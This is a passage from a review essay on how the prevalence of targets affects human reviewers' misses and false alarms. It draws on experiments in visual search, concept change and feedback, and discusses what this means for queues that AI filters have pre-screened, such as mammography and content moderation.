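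When Ishibashi and colleagues asked participants afterwards to estimate prevalence, the averages were 7%, 55% and 92%, so misjudged prevalence does not explain why they fell short of the formula. The comparison with the formula is only rough, because each bag held 18 objects, so the task involved many small judgements and a decision about when to stop. Each person also saw fewer than 20 weapons in the 6% block.

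Norton and colleagues found a similar shortfall with the tilted ellipses, where each trial required only one judgement. In the model they favoured, people mixed their estimate of the recent base rate with a fixed assumption that both categories were equally common. The recent estimate had a weight of 0.58 when people chose a category by pressing a key. With that weight, if one category had recently made up 80% of trials, people would behave as if it made up 67%, and their threshold would move only about half as far as it should. When people set their threshold directly by rotating a line on the screen, the weight was 0.74, so the shortfall was smaller. A more complicated model, in which people watch for sudden changes but hold mistaken beliefs about them, fitted the results equally well.

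Applying these weights to rare targets would be risky. Under the 0.58 rule, people would behave as if about 22% of cases were targets when the true prevalence was 1%, and as if 23% were when it was 3.2%. A filter that raised prevalence from 1% to 3.2% would therefore have almost no effect on the threshold. The 30% miss rate in the 2005 experiment suggests that people adjust more than this when targets are very rare, although stopping early may account for some of those misses.

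### When the evidence is poor

The formula divides by d′, so the best criterion depends more on prevalence when targets are hard to tell from non-targets. For a reviewer with a d′ of 1 instead of 2 and the same costs, raising prevalence from 1% to 3.2% raises the hit rate at the best criterion from 43% to 84% and the false-alarm rate from 12% to 50%. A filter that leaves only difficult cases can therefore make a mistaken belief about prevalence much more harmful.

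Manavalan, Lee and Vilares (2026), in *The influence of visibility and prevalence rate on visual search*, studied how people use the base rate when they cannot see everything. In one experiment they hid the whole display, so participants had to guess whether it contained a target and could learn only from feedback. Targets were present on either 50% or 25% of trials. Participants learned to answer "present" at matching rates, which psychologists call probability matching. At 25% prevalence, someone who answers "present" at random on a quarter of trials is right 62.5% of the time, whereas someone who always answers "absent" is right 75% of the time.

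In another experiment, participants could see either a small or a large part of the display, and they rarely answered "present" when the target was in the hidden part. If both errors are equally bad, "absent" is the better answer, because a target was never more likely than not to begin with, and an empty visible area makes it less likely still. But Manavalan and colleagues found a mixture of strategies when they compared the results with several models. They concluded that people used both prevalence and what they saw but did not combine them in the best way. For a radiologist, the two errors have very unequal consequences, and dense tissue that could hide a cancer may justify further tests even if nothing is visible.

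### Experienced and announced base rates

The available experiments suggest that when an organisation installs a filter, telling reviewers the new prevalence affects their errors less than their experience of it does.

Ishibashi and colleagues showed a symbol before each bag that indicated how likely it was to contain a weapon. In one block, one symbol meant 50% and another meant 6%, and participants learned the meanings as they went along. The symbols changed how long people searched before giving up, but had almost no effect on their errors. The only reliable difference in errors was in that block, where the false alarm rate was 2.4% after the 50% symbol and 1% after the 6% symbol. Ishibashi and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Lau and Huang in which miss rates followed the overall prevalence people had experienced, not the colour cues announcing the next trial's prevalence.

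Tai, Grange and Honey (2026), in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, found that even a short period of training can outweigh an accurate announcement about prevalence. In their experiment, 48 students played firefighters in a virtual burning building and had to remove explosive cylinders that were mixed in with harmless ones of a slightly different width. Each building held 25 cylinders, an average of two or six of them explosive. After the students had trained, the researchers correctly told them whether explosive cylinders would become more common, become rarer or stay about as common.

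Students who went from six explosive cylinders to two removed more harmless cylinders than students for whom the number stayed similar. They had heard that hazards would be rarer but still searched as if hazards were common. Misses were infrequent in every group, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether people trained on rare hazards keep missing them once they become common. Announcements can still affect decisions. Tai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a cue that targets would be extremely rare lowered false alarms and raised misses.

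People's beliefs about their own mistakes can also move the threshold. Kunar and colleagues asked 60 people without medical training to search 500 mammograms, 20 of which (4%) contained a cancer that the researchers had added. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, regardless of how they had done. This group missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms than a group without feedback, but d′ did not differ significantly. Another group, who read that they were missing only about 16.5%, performed much like the group without feedback. Prevalence was the same for every group, but the people who thought they were missing too many cancers may have come to believe that cancers were more common, or they may have become more worried about misses. Either change would lower β, so the results don't show which occurred.

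## Why rare targets are missed: early stopping and lapses of attention

A reviewer can set her criterion correctly and still miss a target, because the criterion only applies to things she has looked at and taken in. She may stop searching before she reaches the target, look at it without recognising it, answer "nothing there" out of habit after giving that answer many times in a row, or let her attention wander. Researchers still disagree about how much each of these failures contributes to the low-prevalence effect. The disagreement matters for filtered queues because a higher base rate should reduce some of these failures but not others.

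### The quitting threshold

Someone who searches an image and finds nothing has to stop at some point, which psychologists call the quitting threshold. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner proposed in 2005 that this threshold falls when targets are rare. The searcher stops a little sooner after each correct "absent" answer, until she spends less time on an image than she would usually need to find a target. Stopping early causes no errors on images without a target, but it can make her miss one when it appears.

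Early stopping is easy to mistake for a change of criterion. Suppose a bag holds 20 objects, and a screener recognises 90% of the weapons she inspects and mistakes 0.5% of the harmless objects she inspects for weapons. If she inspects everything, she flags 91% of the bags with a weapon and 10% of those without one. If she stops after 12 objects chosen at random, she flags 57% and 6%. By the formulas given earlier, c rises from about 0 to 0.7, so she seems to have become much more conservative, although she judges each object as before. Urging her to be more suspicious would not make her inspect the other eight objects.

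In this example d′ also falls, from 2.6 to 1.7. Caruso and colleagues found no consistent fall in d′ across the experiments they pooled, so participants in those experiments probably didn't typically stop this early.

### Evidence from eye movements and response times

Researchers can use eye tracking to check whether a searcher ever looked at a target she missed. As prevalence falls, people look at fewer of the objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on baggage screening. A lower quitting threshold would have this effect. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* cites studies of radiologists in which more than a third of the cancers they missed were in areas they had never looked at.

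That leaves many cancers that radiologists looked at and still missed. Psychologists call these "look but fail to see" errors. Wolfe (2024) concludes that most of them are random in a basic search task, so the same person might well spot the same target on another try. The conference abstract *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a test of this in which 22 people searched for Ts among Ls and saw each display twice. If misses are random, the chance of missing twice is the square of the chance of missing once. When a display held two clearly visible Ts, people missed a T on both showings 4.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. When one of the two was faint, they did so 17.8% of the time. A filter that leaves mostly faint targets therefore probably leaves more misses that a second look won't fix.

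Response times help separate the other causes. If people are stopping early, their "absent" answers should get quicker as targets get rarer. Someone who answers from habit may realise her mistake just after pressing the key, which would slow her down on the next image. Mind wandering might make people both slower and less accurate.

### The dispute over habitual key presses

Fleck and Mitroff argued in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007) that many searchers who miss a rare target have in fact seen it. They proposed that searchers become so used to pressing the "absent" key that they press it before they can stop themselves.

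In one experiment, 20 young adults looked for a tool, such as a hammer or a drill, among up to 18 blurred photographs of objects. Each person completed 1,400 trials, in blocks where 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays contained a tool. Nobody received feedback. Half of the participants could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses without the extra key | Misses with the key, before corrections | Misses with the key, after corrections |
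|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

The two groups missed similar numbers of tools at first, but the people with the extra key then corrected more than half of their misses of the rarest tools. Misses made up 94% of all corrections. The response times fit the same explanation. People without the key answered about 0.23 seconds faster just before a miss than just before a hit, and they slowed down by about 0.16 seconds after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong.

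Fleck and Mitroff went further than their data allow when they concluded that prevalence does not influence errors if people can correct themselves. Even after corrections, the miss rate was 10% for rare tools and 4% for common ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people and each saw just 20 tools in the 2% block, so the experiment could easily have failed to detect a real effect.

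Other researchers soon found limits to this explanation. If haste were the main problem, slowing people down should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried this in 2007 by penalising very fast answers with "speeding tickets", but people still missed rare targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, this was one of seven changes they tested, only one of which improved detection of rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff replied that participants might have waited before starting to search, or that the delay might have been too short to overcome the habit. Wolfe and Van Wert later found that people did not rush their "present" answers when 98% of bags held a target, which also counts against habit as a complete explanation.

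Experiments that Rich and colleagues published in 2008 suggest that both sides were partly right. They compared a difficult search, in which people had to examine the arrangement of each shape, with a very easy one, in which a simple feature made the target stand out. People missed rare targets in both, seemingly because they stopped too soon in the difficult search and pressed the wrong key in the easy one. When the researchers imposed a minimum delay before any answer, the prevalence effect disappeared from the easy search but not from the difficult one.

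In another of their experiments, every display contained a target, and people reported which way it was turned. With two possible orientations, people made more errors on the rare one. With four, low prevalence did not raise errors. People may form a strong habit of giving the common answer only when a task has two possible answers, as many review queues do.

*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites two studies in which a correction key made only a marginal difference to the prevalence effect when the task was difficult. Filters remove the easy cases, so habitual key presses are probably a minor cause of misses in most filtered queues.

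Pace matters as well. People in the tool experiment took less than three seconds per display on average. Fleck and Mitroff noted that radiologists usually spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and they cited a 2003 study that found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy. However, the more recent *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and American airport screeners do miss more targets when targets are rare. A baggage screener who spends three to five seconds on each bag might miss a target because of a slip of the finger, but it seems unlikely that a radiologist who has studied an image for a minute would miss a tumour that way.

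### Mind wandering

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) proposed in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* that long runs of displays without a target bore people, and that their attention is elsewhere when a target appears. In an online experiment, 60 people searched for a coloured T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T was present in 10% of the displays for 27 participants and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

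People missed more targets when they reported that their minds had wandered, especially in the low-prevalence group. Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models that predicted people's answers from prevalence, mind wandering, or both. For displays that contained a target, the best model used only mind wandering. The data favoured it by about eight or ten to one over the models that included both, and by more than a thousand to one over any model without mind wandering.

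Dewis and colleagues do not conclude from this that rarity itself has no effect on misses, although a literal reading would imply it. A second comparison, based on how well each model would predict new answers, could not reliably separate the models that included mind wandering. In the model with every effect included, prevalence still mattered on its own. They conclude that low prevalence makes people's minds wander, that this causes many of the misses, and that prevalence also has some direct effect. They also suspect that they underestimated the role of mind wandering, because a question after every fourth display or so may have drawn people's attention back to the task.

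The title seems too confident, because the researchers measured mind wandering but did not control it. Low prevalence also clearly raised reports of mind wandering after displays with a target, but not after displays without one. People can't know in advance which kind of display is coming, so if boredom were the cause, reports should have risen after both. Perhaps the sudden appearance of a rare T made people notice that they had been thinking about something else. Some may also have sensed that they had just missed one and blamed their attention. The researchers withheld feedback to prevent this, but people in the tool experiment often recognised their misses without feedback.

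Response times suggest that mind wandering and early stopping are different problems. People took slightly longer to answer "absent" when their minds had wandered, whereas low prevalence made those answers quicker. A distracted reviewer may therefore spend plenty of time on a case without taking it in, and a minimum time per case would not catch the lapse.

### Thorough searches that still miss

*No stone unturned* (Dewis, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) reports that people missed rare targets even though they did not stop searching any sooner. The task was an interactive search, in which people have to move things to see everything. Participants turned virtual cubes on a screen to look for a T among the Ls on the cubes' faces. One experiment had 53 participants and four cubes per display, and the other had 50 participants and eight cubes. A T was present in either 10% or 50% of the displays,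 and participants got no feedback after the practice trials.

People in the low-prevalence groups, where Ts were rare, missed more of them, though the effect was weaker than in most earlier research. But they took just as long to answer "absent" as people in the high-prevalence groups, turned the cubes just as fast, and revealed about 95% of the hidden faces. The evidence favoured no difference in response times by at least nine to one. Of the Ts they missed, 92% had been in view, compared with 96% in the high-prevalence groups.

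So failing to turn a cube caused almost none of these misses. Dewis and colleagues think that people had probably become more reluctant to accept a shape as a T. Mind wandering could also explain the result, since people can turn every cube while thinking about something else, but the researchers did not ask about it. They also did not track eye movements, and they counted a face as revealed if it was on screen for a quarter of a second, so people may never have looked directly at some of the Ts they missed.

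The results with cubes show that low prevalence does not always make people stop early. Dewis and colleagues suggest that people may find it hard to keep track of which faces they have checked as the cubes turn, and so search more carefully to reassure themselves. Each display also held only a few cubes, and people would probably be less thorough in a more cluttered search. Some review work requires people to uncover items one at a time, as when a moderator opens each attachment to a reported message. A log showing that she opened every attachment is poor evidence that she would have noticed a violation.

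### Rare and unexpected kinds of target

Prevalence also varies between kinds of target. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (2014), Mitroff and Biggs used millions of searches from Airport Scanner, the phone game described earlier in which players found only about a quarter of the rarest illegal items. The hit rate for each kind of item rose with the logarithm of its frequency, and this relationship accounted for about 92% of the variation in hit rate between items. Under this relationship, going from one in 10,000 bags to one in 1,000 raises the hit rate by as many percentage points as going from one in 1,000 to one in 100.

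This is some evidence that relative changes in frequency matter more than absolute ones, a question the pooled experiments could not settle. If so, a filter that triples the frequency of a rare target could help noticeably even though the target stays rare. But the comparison is between different items, and nobody tested the effect of changing a single item's frequency. Mitroff and Biggs give the example of architectural distortion, a distorted pattern of breast tissue that can indicate cancer. It appears in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms, so it would stay rare in most filtered queues.

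Some rare targets are more likely to be missed than others. In *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, O'Donnell and Wyble (2022) first asked 44 students to list things that passengers may not carry onto a plane. Twenty-three named knives and nobody named gas cans (containers for petrol). Another 50 students then searched displays of four objects for prohibited items, with two seconds for each display and feedback after every answer. Half the displays contained a target. For some students, 90% of the targets were knives and 10% were gas cans, and for the others the proportions were reversed.

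| Target | Found when common | Found when rare |
|---|---|---|
| Knife | 94.7% | 83.8% |
| Gas can | 87.8% | 44.8% |
| Water bottle | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Firework | 91.9% | 59.6% |

The last two rows, from a second experiment with 51 students, make it less likely that knives are simply easier to see than gas cans. Twelve of the 44 students had listed water bottles and only two had listed fireworks. People found both equally well when they were common, but missed more fireworks than water bottles when each was rare. With only two pairs of objects, though, some other difference between the objects could still be responsible.

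O'Donnell and Wyble explain the results with a model in which a searcher is readier to notice some kinds of target than others. At the start she is readiest for the kinds that come to mind first. Each time she finds a target, she becomes readier for that kind, and her readiness for kinds she hasn't found fades. It fades more slowly for typical members of the category, because each target she finds also reminds her of the category as a whole.

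A filter that settles blatant cases tends to remove familiar targets, like the knives, and leave unusual ones, like the gas cans. High overall prevalence does little to stop people from missing a rare type of target. Half of the displays contained something prohibited, and people still missed more than half of the rare gas cans. But they found common gas cans slightly more often than rare knives, so reviewers may get used to an unusual kind of target if the filter sends them enough examples. The targets that software finds easy may also differ from those that come readily to a person's mind, so some of the targets left in a queue will be familiar.

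### Predictions for queues with more or fewer targets

In the earlier example queues, a filter raised prevalence from 1% to 3.2% in the first and lowered it to 0.6% in the second. If early stopping is the main problem, reviewers of the first queue should search longer and miss fewer targets, and reviewers of the second should give up sooner. The improvement in the first may be small, since nearly 97% of its cases still contain no target. It may also depend on feedback. Cox, in a 2026 conference abstract, reports that low prevalence led to quicker "absent" answers and more misses when people received feedback, but had no reliable effect on speed or misses when they didn't. Harder cases could also cancel the benefit. If each image now contains more to check, a reviewer who searches for as long as before will cover less of it.

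Habitual answers depend on long runs of the same response. The average run of non-targets between two targets is 99 cases at 1% prevalence, about 30 at 3.2% and about 165 at 0.6%. Habit should therefore weaken in the 3.2% queue and strengthen in the 0.6% queue, but mainly where reviewers decide within seconds. If most cases are targets, as in the simulated ultrasound queue, reviewers could develop a habit of answering "target" and produce false alarms.

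The prediction for mind wandering is less certain. A queue with more targets should be less monotonous, and difficult cases may hold a reviewer's attention better than plainly normal ones, at least until she tires. The scarcity of targets in the 0.6% queue would encourage wandering, while the difficulty of the cases might discourage it. The experiment by Dewis and colleagues can't show which influence is stronger, because it compared 10% with 50% prevalence and used equally simple displays throughout.

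Failures to recognise a target depend more on how often the reviewer sees that kind of target than on overall prevalence. A filter that triples overall prevalence by passing on more of the familiar targets may not help her recognise an unusual one, and could make it harder to notice if each find primes her to look for the familiar kind. In the 0.6% queue, the blatant targets are gone and only 18 targets remain among nearly 3,000 cases. If those 18 are of several kinds, she will rarely see any one kind often enough to learn what to look for.

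## Judging without feedback or clear examples

When a moderator decides whether an insult is bad enough to remove, she compares it, often without noticing, with other posts she has read recently. A filter may remove the blatant threats, the plainly harmless jokes or both before she sees them. Unless someone tells her whether her decisions were right, she has little besides the remaining posts to check her standard against.

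### Range-frequency theory

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory, which describes how people rate an item against the others they have seen. The rating is a compromise between two numbers. The range value, R, is how far the item lies along the range from the lowest item to the highest. The frequency value, F, is the share of the other items that rank below it.

R = (s − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

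F = number of items below it / number of other items

rating = w × R + (1 − w) × F

Here s is the item's position on the underlying scale, such as a post's severity, and w is the weight a person gives to the range.

Suppose a moderator reads nine posts with severities of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 and 10, and w is 0.5. The post with severity 4 has an R of 0.4 and an F of 4/8, so its rating is 0.45. The table shows how the ratings of three posts change when a filter removes some of the others.

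| Posts she reads | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Without the two worst | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Without the two mildest | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| Without either pair | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

If she takes down every post she rates above 0.5, she normally leaves the severity-4 post up and removes the severity-5 post. She removes both once software deletes the worst posts, and leaves both up if it clears the mildest posts instead. When software removes both the mildest and the worst posts, her decisions on these three posts stay the same, but the mild one seems milder to her and the serious one seems worse.

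In this theory, the share of targets in the queue matters less than which cases the filter removed. A mammogram might look more suspicious than 80% of the images in the full stream. If software clears the least suspicious 70%, the same mammogram looks more suspicious than only a third of the remaining images, so its F falls from 0.80 to 0.33. Prevalence may have risen by only two percentage points. Real filters don't remove cases in exactly the order a radiologist would, so the true change would be smaller.

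Such comparisons affect numerical estimates as well as labels. In *Context Effects in the Judgment of Visual Relative-Frequency*, people overestimated proportions more when the proportions they saw were generally lower.

### Prevalence-induced concept change

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, tested what happens to a category when clear members become rare. In the first of seven studies, 21 Harvard students saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. They decided whether each dot was blue, without being told whether they were right. For some students, half the dots came from the blue half of the scale throughout. For the others, that share fell from 50% to 6% between the 200th and 351st dots. By the end, the second group was calling dots blue that it had earlier called not blue, while the first group's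 judgements had hardly changed.

Levari and colleagues call this widening of a category "prevalence-induced concept change." It also occurred when blue dots suddenly became rare, and when the researchers told people in advance that blue dots would become less common. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer of the ambiguous dots blue.

In another version, the researchers asked some students to judge the same colour the same way throughout, and offered some of them a $10 bonus for being among the five most consistent. The concept still widened, but the bonus seemed to help, since the estimated shift was about 30% smaller than in students given no such instruction. The instruction without the bonus did not reduce the shift.

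The other two studies used judgements closer to those in review work. In one, 48 students decided whether computer-generated faces were threatening. When threatening faces became rare, the students began to see more neutral faces as threats. In the other, 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals. For half the students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it is a remedy for itching.

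Parducci's range-frequency theory predicts these results. A dot at the midpoint of the colour scale is bluer than about half of the dots at first, but bluer than 94% of them once only 6% come from the blue half. If range and frequency are weighted equally, the dot's rating rises from 0.50 to 0.72, even though the range of colours is the same. Levari later argued in *Range-frequency effects can explain and eliminate prevalence-induced concept change* (2022) that the theory accounts for the effect. A theory in which people keep adjusting their criterion also predicts the size and timing of the colour shift, according to the conference abstract *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*.

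Ammalainen and Eppinger's *Confidence in Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* cites earlier work in which some people, particularly older adults, did not shift their concepts. The seven original studies used only students. The dots, faces and proposals they judged had no objectively correct answers, so the studies show that people became inconsistent but can't show that their later judgements were less accurate.

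### How feedback reverses the shift

Concept change looks like the opposite of the low-prevalence effect, because the students in Levari's study became more willing to call something a target as targets became rare. The difference matters for a queue where software has already removed the blatant targets, because the low-prevalence effect predicts more misses there, while concept change predicts more false alarms.

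Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, suspected that feedback was responsible. They repeated the dot task online and analysed data from 51 people. Each person judged 600 dots with a message after every answer saying whether it was right, and another 600 without. In both conditions, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue half of the scale, and then only 10% did. Once blue became rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. In an earlier pilot, the shift away from answering "blue" with feedback was about twice as large as the shift towards it without feedback.

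A second experiment, in which 48 people sorted rounded shapes from bumpy ones, gave similar results, except that people who did the feedback condition first showed no liberal shift afterwards. They seemed to keep the conservative criterion they had just learned.

Lyu and colleagues think people monitor different things in the two conditions. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of targets and wrongly flags 10% of non-targets. The table shows what she would experience over 100 cases.

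| Targets in 100 cases | Misses | False alarms | Cases she flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 | 18 |

With feedback, a participant notices at 10% prevalence that nearly all her errors are false alarms, and she becomes more reluctant to flag. Without feedback, she can notice only that she used to flag half the cases and now flags fewer than a fifth. If she doesn't realise that targets have become rarer, she may conclude that she is missing them and start flagging more. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure what people were monitoring. The shift toward flagging more readily would also be explained if people were comparing each dot with recent ones.

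*The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) found a similar reversal when people searched for a T among Ls. People missed more targets when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback. The 98 people without feedback instead raised more false alarms when targets appeared in 20% of the displays than when they appeared in 80%.

### Where removing feedback only removes the shift

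With more realistic images, the liberal shift is weak or absent. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, Wolfe (2022) collected more than 300,000 decisions from 803 users of a medical image-labelling app, who judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. Users saw blocks of 80 images, of which either 50% or 20% were melanomas, and did each block with or without feedback. With feedback, they were clearly more conservative when melanomas were rarer. Without feedback, c was 0.34 at 50% prevalence and 0.31 at 20%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

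*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) reports the same pattern with images of white blood cells. The targets were blast cells, abnormal cells that are often a sign of leukaemia. The participants were 25 novices and 21 people with professional experience, most of them medical technologists. Each judged 360 images with feedback and 360 without, and in both sets the share of blast cells dropped from 50% to 20% after 120 images.

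With feedback, both groups became more conservative after the drop, though the professionals shifted less. Among people who started without feedback, c went from 0.04 to −0.09 for novices and from 0.37 to 0.31 for professionals. Both shifts were liberal, but neither was statistically significant. These comparisons included nine professionals and 13 novices, so a modest liberal shift could have gone undetected.

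Caruso and colleagues describe a study by Song and Wolfe in which people became more conservative about reporting rare road hazards only if they received feedback. Without feedback, they were more liberal by comparison, but not enough to reverse the effect. *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect* describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which people watched a third of a second of road video and said whether the driver needed to react immediately. In most of these experiments, hazards appeared in 50% of the clips in one session and 4% in another.

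Lyu and colleagues also cite a study in which fingerprint examiners became more conservative when they received feedback and showed no shift without it.

The liberal shift appears with dots but hardly at all with cells. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that the difference depends on whether there is a clear standard for the right answer. People can freely move the line between blue and purple, but rarity doesn't change what counts as a T. Nobody has tested this explanation systematically. The size of the change in prevalence may also matter, since blue dots fell to 6% or 10% of the total, while melanomas and blast cells fell only to 20%.

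If the explanation about standards is right, moderators applying a vague harassment rule are more likely to widen their concept than security officers looking for guns. A reviewer who already knows that targets are rare may also become conservative without any feedback, as people did in an earlier experiment with blood cells when they learned the prevalence before each block.

### An experiment with deferred cases

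No participants in these experiments were told that software had selected the cases. Pesenti and colleagues did tell participants this in the user study that followed their tests of deferral algorithms. They recruited 300 people online and kept the 226 who left the experiment's browser tab no more than once. The participants read that an AI model had classified some galaxy images itself and passed 150 others to a person. They had to classify each of those galaxies as smooth (fading evenly from its centre) or non-smooth (with visible features such as spiral arms).

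One group of 73 people saw equal numbers of the two kinds. Smooth galaxies made up 90% of the images for a second group of 72 and 10% for a third group of 81. Every group's images came from the same two pools of 135, so the typical difficulty of each kind stayed the same. Everyone first saw six examples of each kind and did four practice trials. Nobody learned the proportions or received feedback.

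| Share of smooth galaxies | Correct on smooth | Correct on non-smooth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% |

The two approximate figures are derived from the groups' overall accuracy. People did worst on whichever kind of image was most common, the reverse of the low-prevalence effect. Overall accuracy was 75% in the balanced group but 65% and 66% in the lopsided ones, because most of their images were of the kind people judged badly.

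When smooth galaxies were rare, people needed less evidence to call a galaxy smooth, but they were only a little worse at telling the two kinds apart. If we treat smooth galaxies as the targets and apply the formulas for c and d′, the criterion c falls from about 0.4 when smooth galaxies are common to −0.2 when they are rare. The change in d′ is much smaller, from about 1.4 in the first two rows of the table to 1.2 in the third.

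### Expecting balanced answers

Pesenti and colleagues attribute this to what they call the test-taker's effect. Students who have answered "C" several times in a row on a multiple-choice exam may doubt themselves and change an answer, because they expect the correct letters to be mixed. Participants who saw one smooth galaxy after another may likewise have felt that a non-smooth one was due.

The answers fit this account. The true share of smooth galaxies ranged from 10% to 90%, but "smooth" made up only about 39% to 57% of the answers, by my calculation from the accuracy figures. However, concept change would produce the same pattern. When smooth galaxies are rare, a slightly blurred spiral looks smooth compared with the others, so people would call more of the ambiguous images smooth even if they had no belief about how many smooth galaxies there should be. The researchers don't discuss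 this possibility.

Their main evidence for the expectation of balance comes from people's switches from one answer to the other. In the lopsided groups, the longer the run of identical answers before a switch, the less likely the switch was to be correct. There was no such decline in the balanced group.

But this could happen even if each answer was independent of the ones before. In the group with 90% smooth galaxies, about 98% of "smooth" answers were correct, but only about 20% of "non-smooth" answers were. Long runs were mostly runs of "smooth", so the change that ended them was usually to "non-smooth", which was mostly wrong. If I assume independent answers and the accuracy in the table, a change after a run of exactly one answer is correct about 64% of the time, and a change after a run of exactly five about 43%. The analysis did not account for which answer people changed to, so it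 can't distinguish a belief that a different answer was due from the difference in accuracy between the two answers.

A better test would be to tell some participants the true proportions. If a false expectation of balance causes the effect, telling them should remove most of it. If participants are comparing each galaxy with recent ones, telling them may help little, since warnings did not stop concept change in the dot experiments. Pesenti and colleagues recommend telling reviewers that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test whether this helps.

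The participants were also lay people doing a ten-minute task with only a small bonus at stake. Trained reviewers with a written policy and years of experience may apply a steadier standard. The direction of the effect is still a useful warning, because this is one of the few experiments in which people worked through a queue they believed software had left for them.

The previous case can influence even professionals' decisions. In *Decision Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) found that asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires all tended to alternate their decisions. For example, a judge who had just granted asylum was somewhat less likely to grant it in the next case, for reasons unrelated to the merits. The economists mainly attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one outcome makes the other more likely. They could not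 entirely rule out a contrast effect, in which a strong application makes the next one look weaker. Under either explanation, both the order and the mix of cases in a review queue would affect decisions.

### Feedback in working queues

In the laboratory, participants get feedback on every decision within a second. Working reviewers rarely get anything like it because, as Lyu and colleagues point out, an organisation that already knew every answer would not need reviewers.

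Any feedback reviewers get tends to concern the items they flag rather than the ones they pass. Wolfe notes that airport officers may learn the truth about a suspicious bag because someone opens it on the spot, but they probably get no feedback about a weapon they miss. A radiologist can find out fairly soon whether a woman she recalled has cancer, but she may not learn of a cancer she missed until a year or two later, if anyone tells her. Moderators may hear about posts they removed wrongly when users appeal, but a harmful post they left up may draw no further complaint.

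This kind of feedback shows reviewers their false alarms but hides most of their misses. The reasoning of Lyu and colleagues suggests that it could make reviewers more conservative than complete feedback would. That is only a guess, because their experiments compared full feedback with none, and they say the effects of delayed or partial feedback still need testing.

When feedback is missing, earlier experience may partly replace it. In the skin-lesion study, people who had received feedback in one block were more conservative in the next if melanomas had been rare and more liberal if they had been common. The effect showed no sign of fading in blocks that began more than two hours later. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on later ones.

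A reviewer could therefore bring a threshold from her training or from the unfiltered stream into a filtered queue and keep it there. The professionals in the blood-cell study may have done this. They had received no feedback and were conservative from the start, even when half the images showed blast cells, perhaps because such cells are rare in their work. Lyu and colleagues note that many large hospitals use an automated analyser to screen blood samples. The technologist then sees a higher share of abnormal cells than in the original samples, and the pathologist sees a higher share still. Both may know that abnormal cells are rare among patients, but that base rate doesn't apply to the images they review.

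## What happens to readers when software clears normal medical scans

Early estimates of how much work software could save in breast screening assumed that radiologists would judge the remaining mammograms as before. Rodriguez-Ruiz, Lång and colleagues (2019), in *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening by automatic identification*, reused about 2,650 examinations that 101 radiologists had rated in nine earlier studies. Software gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. To simulate a filter, the researchers changed the radiologists' ratings of low-scoring examinations to the lowest level of suspicion and kept all other ratings the same. Clearing examinations that scored 5 or below would have removed 47% of all examinations and 7% of those with cancer.

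The radiologists' average AUC (area under the curve, a measure of discrimination across all possible thresholds) changed by less than 1%. But AUC does not depend on the threshold a reader uses, so it could stay the same even if the new mix led readers to recall many more women. The original ratings also came from people who were already seeing far more cancer than in screening, because about a quarter of the examinations showed cancer. Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues said they assumed "invariance in human behavior", and expected that radiologists might find more cancers once cancer was more common.

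Researchers still assume that doctors make the same decisions after software removes the normal scans. Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, simulated a filter on retinal photographs that three specialists had already graded. For one specialist, 6% of the photographs showed diabetic eye disease that needed referral. The software would have left that specialist about 490 of 6,767 photographs, at least 402 of them showing the disease. The simulation kept the specialist's original decisions, even though the share of photographs showing the disease would have risen from 6% to more than 80%. Park and colleagues list these fixed decisions among the study's limitations.

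### The same mammograms in the clinic and the laboratory

Radiologists' behaviour seems to change with prevalence, although the experiments can't isolate its effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, describe a 2003 laboratory experiment by David Gur's group in which prevalence did not affect the AUC. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, they found readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence, which suggests that their criterion had shifted.

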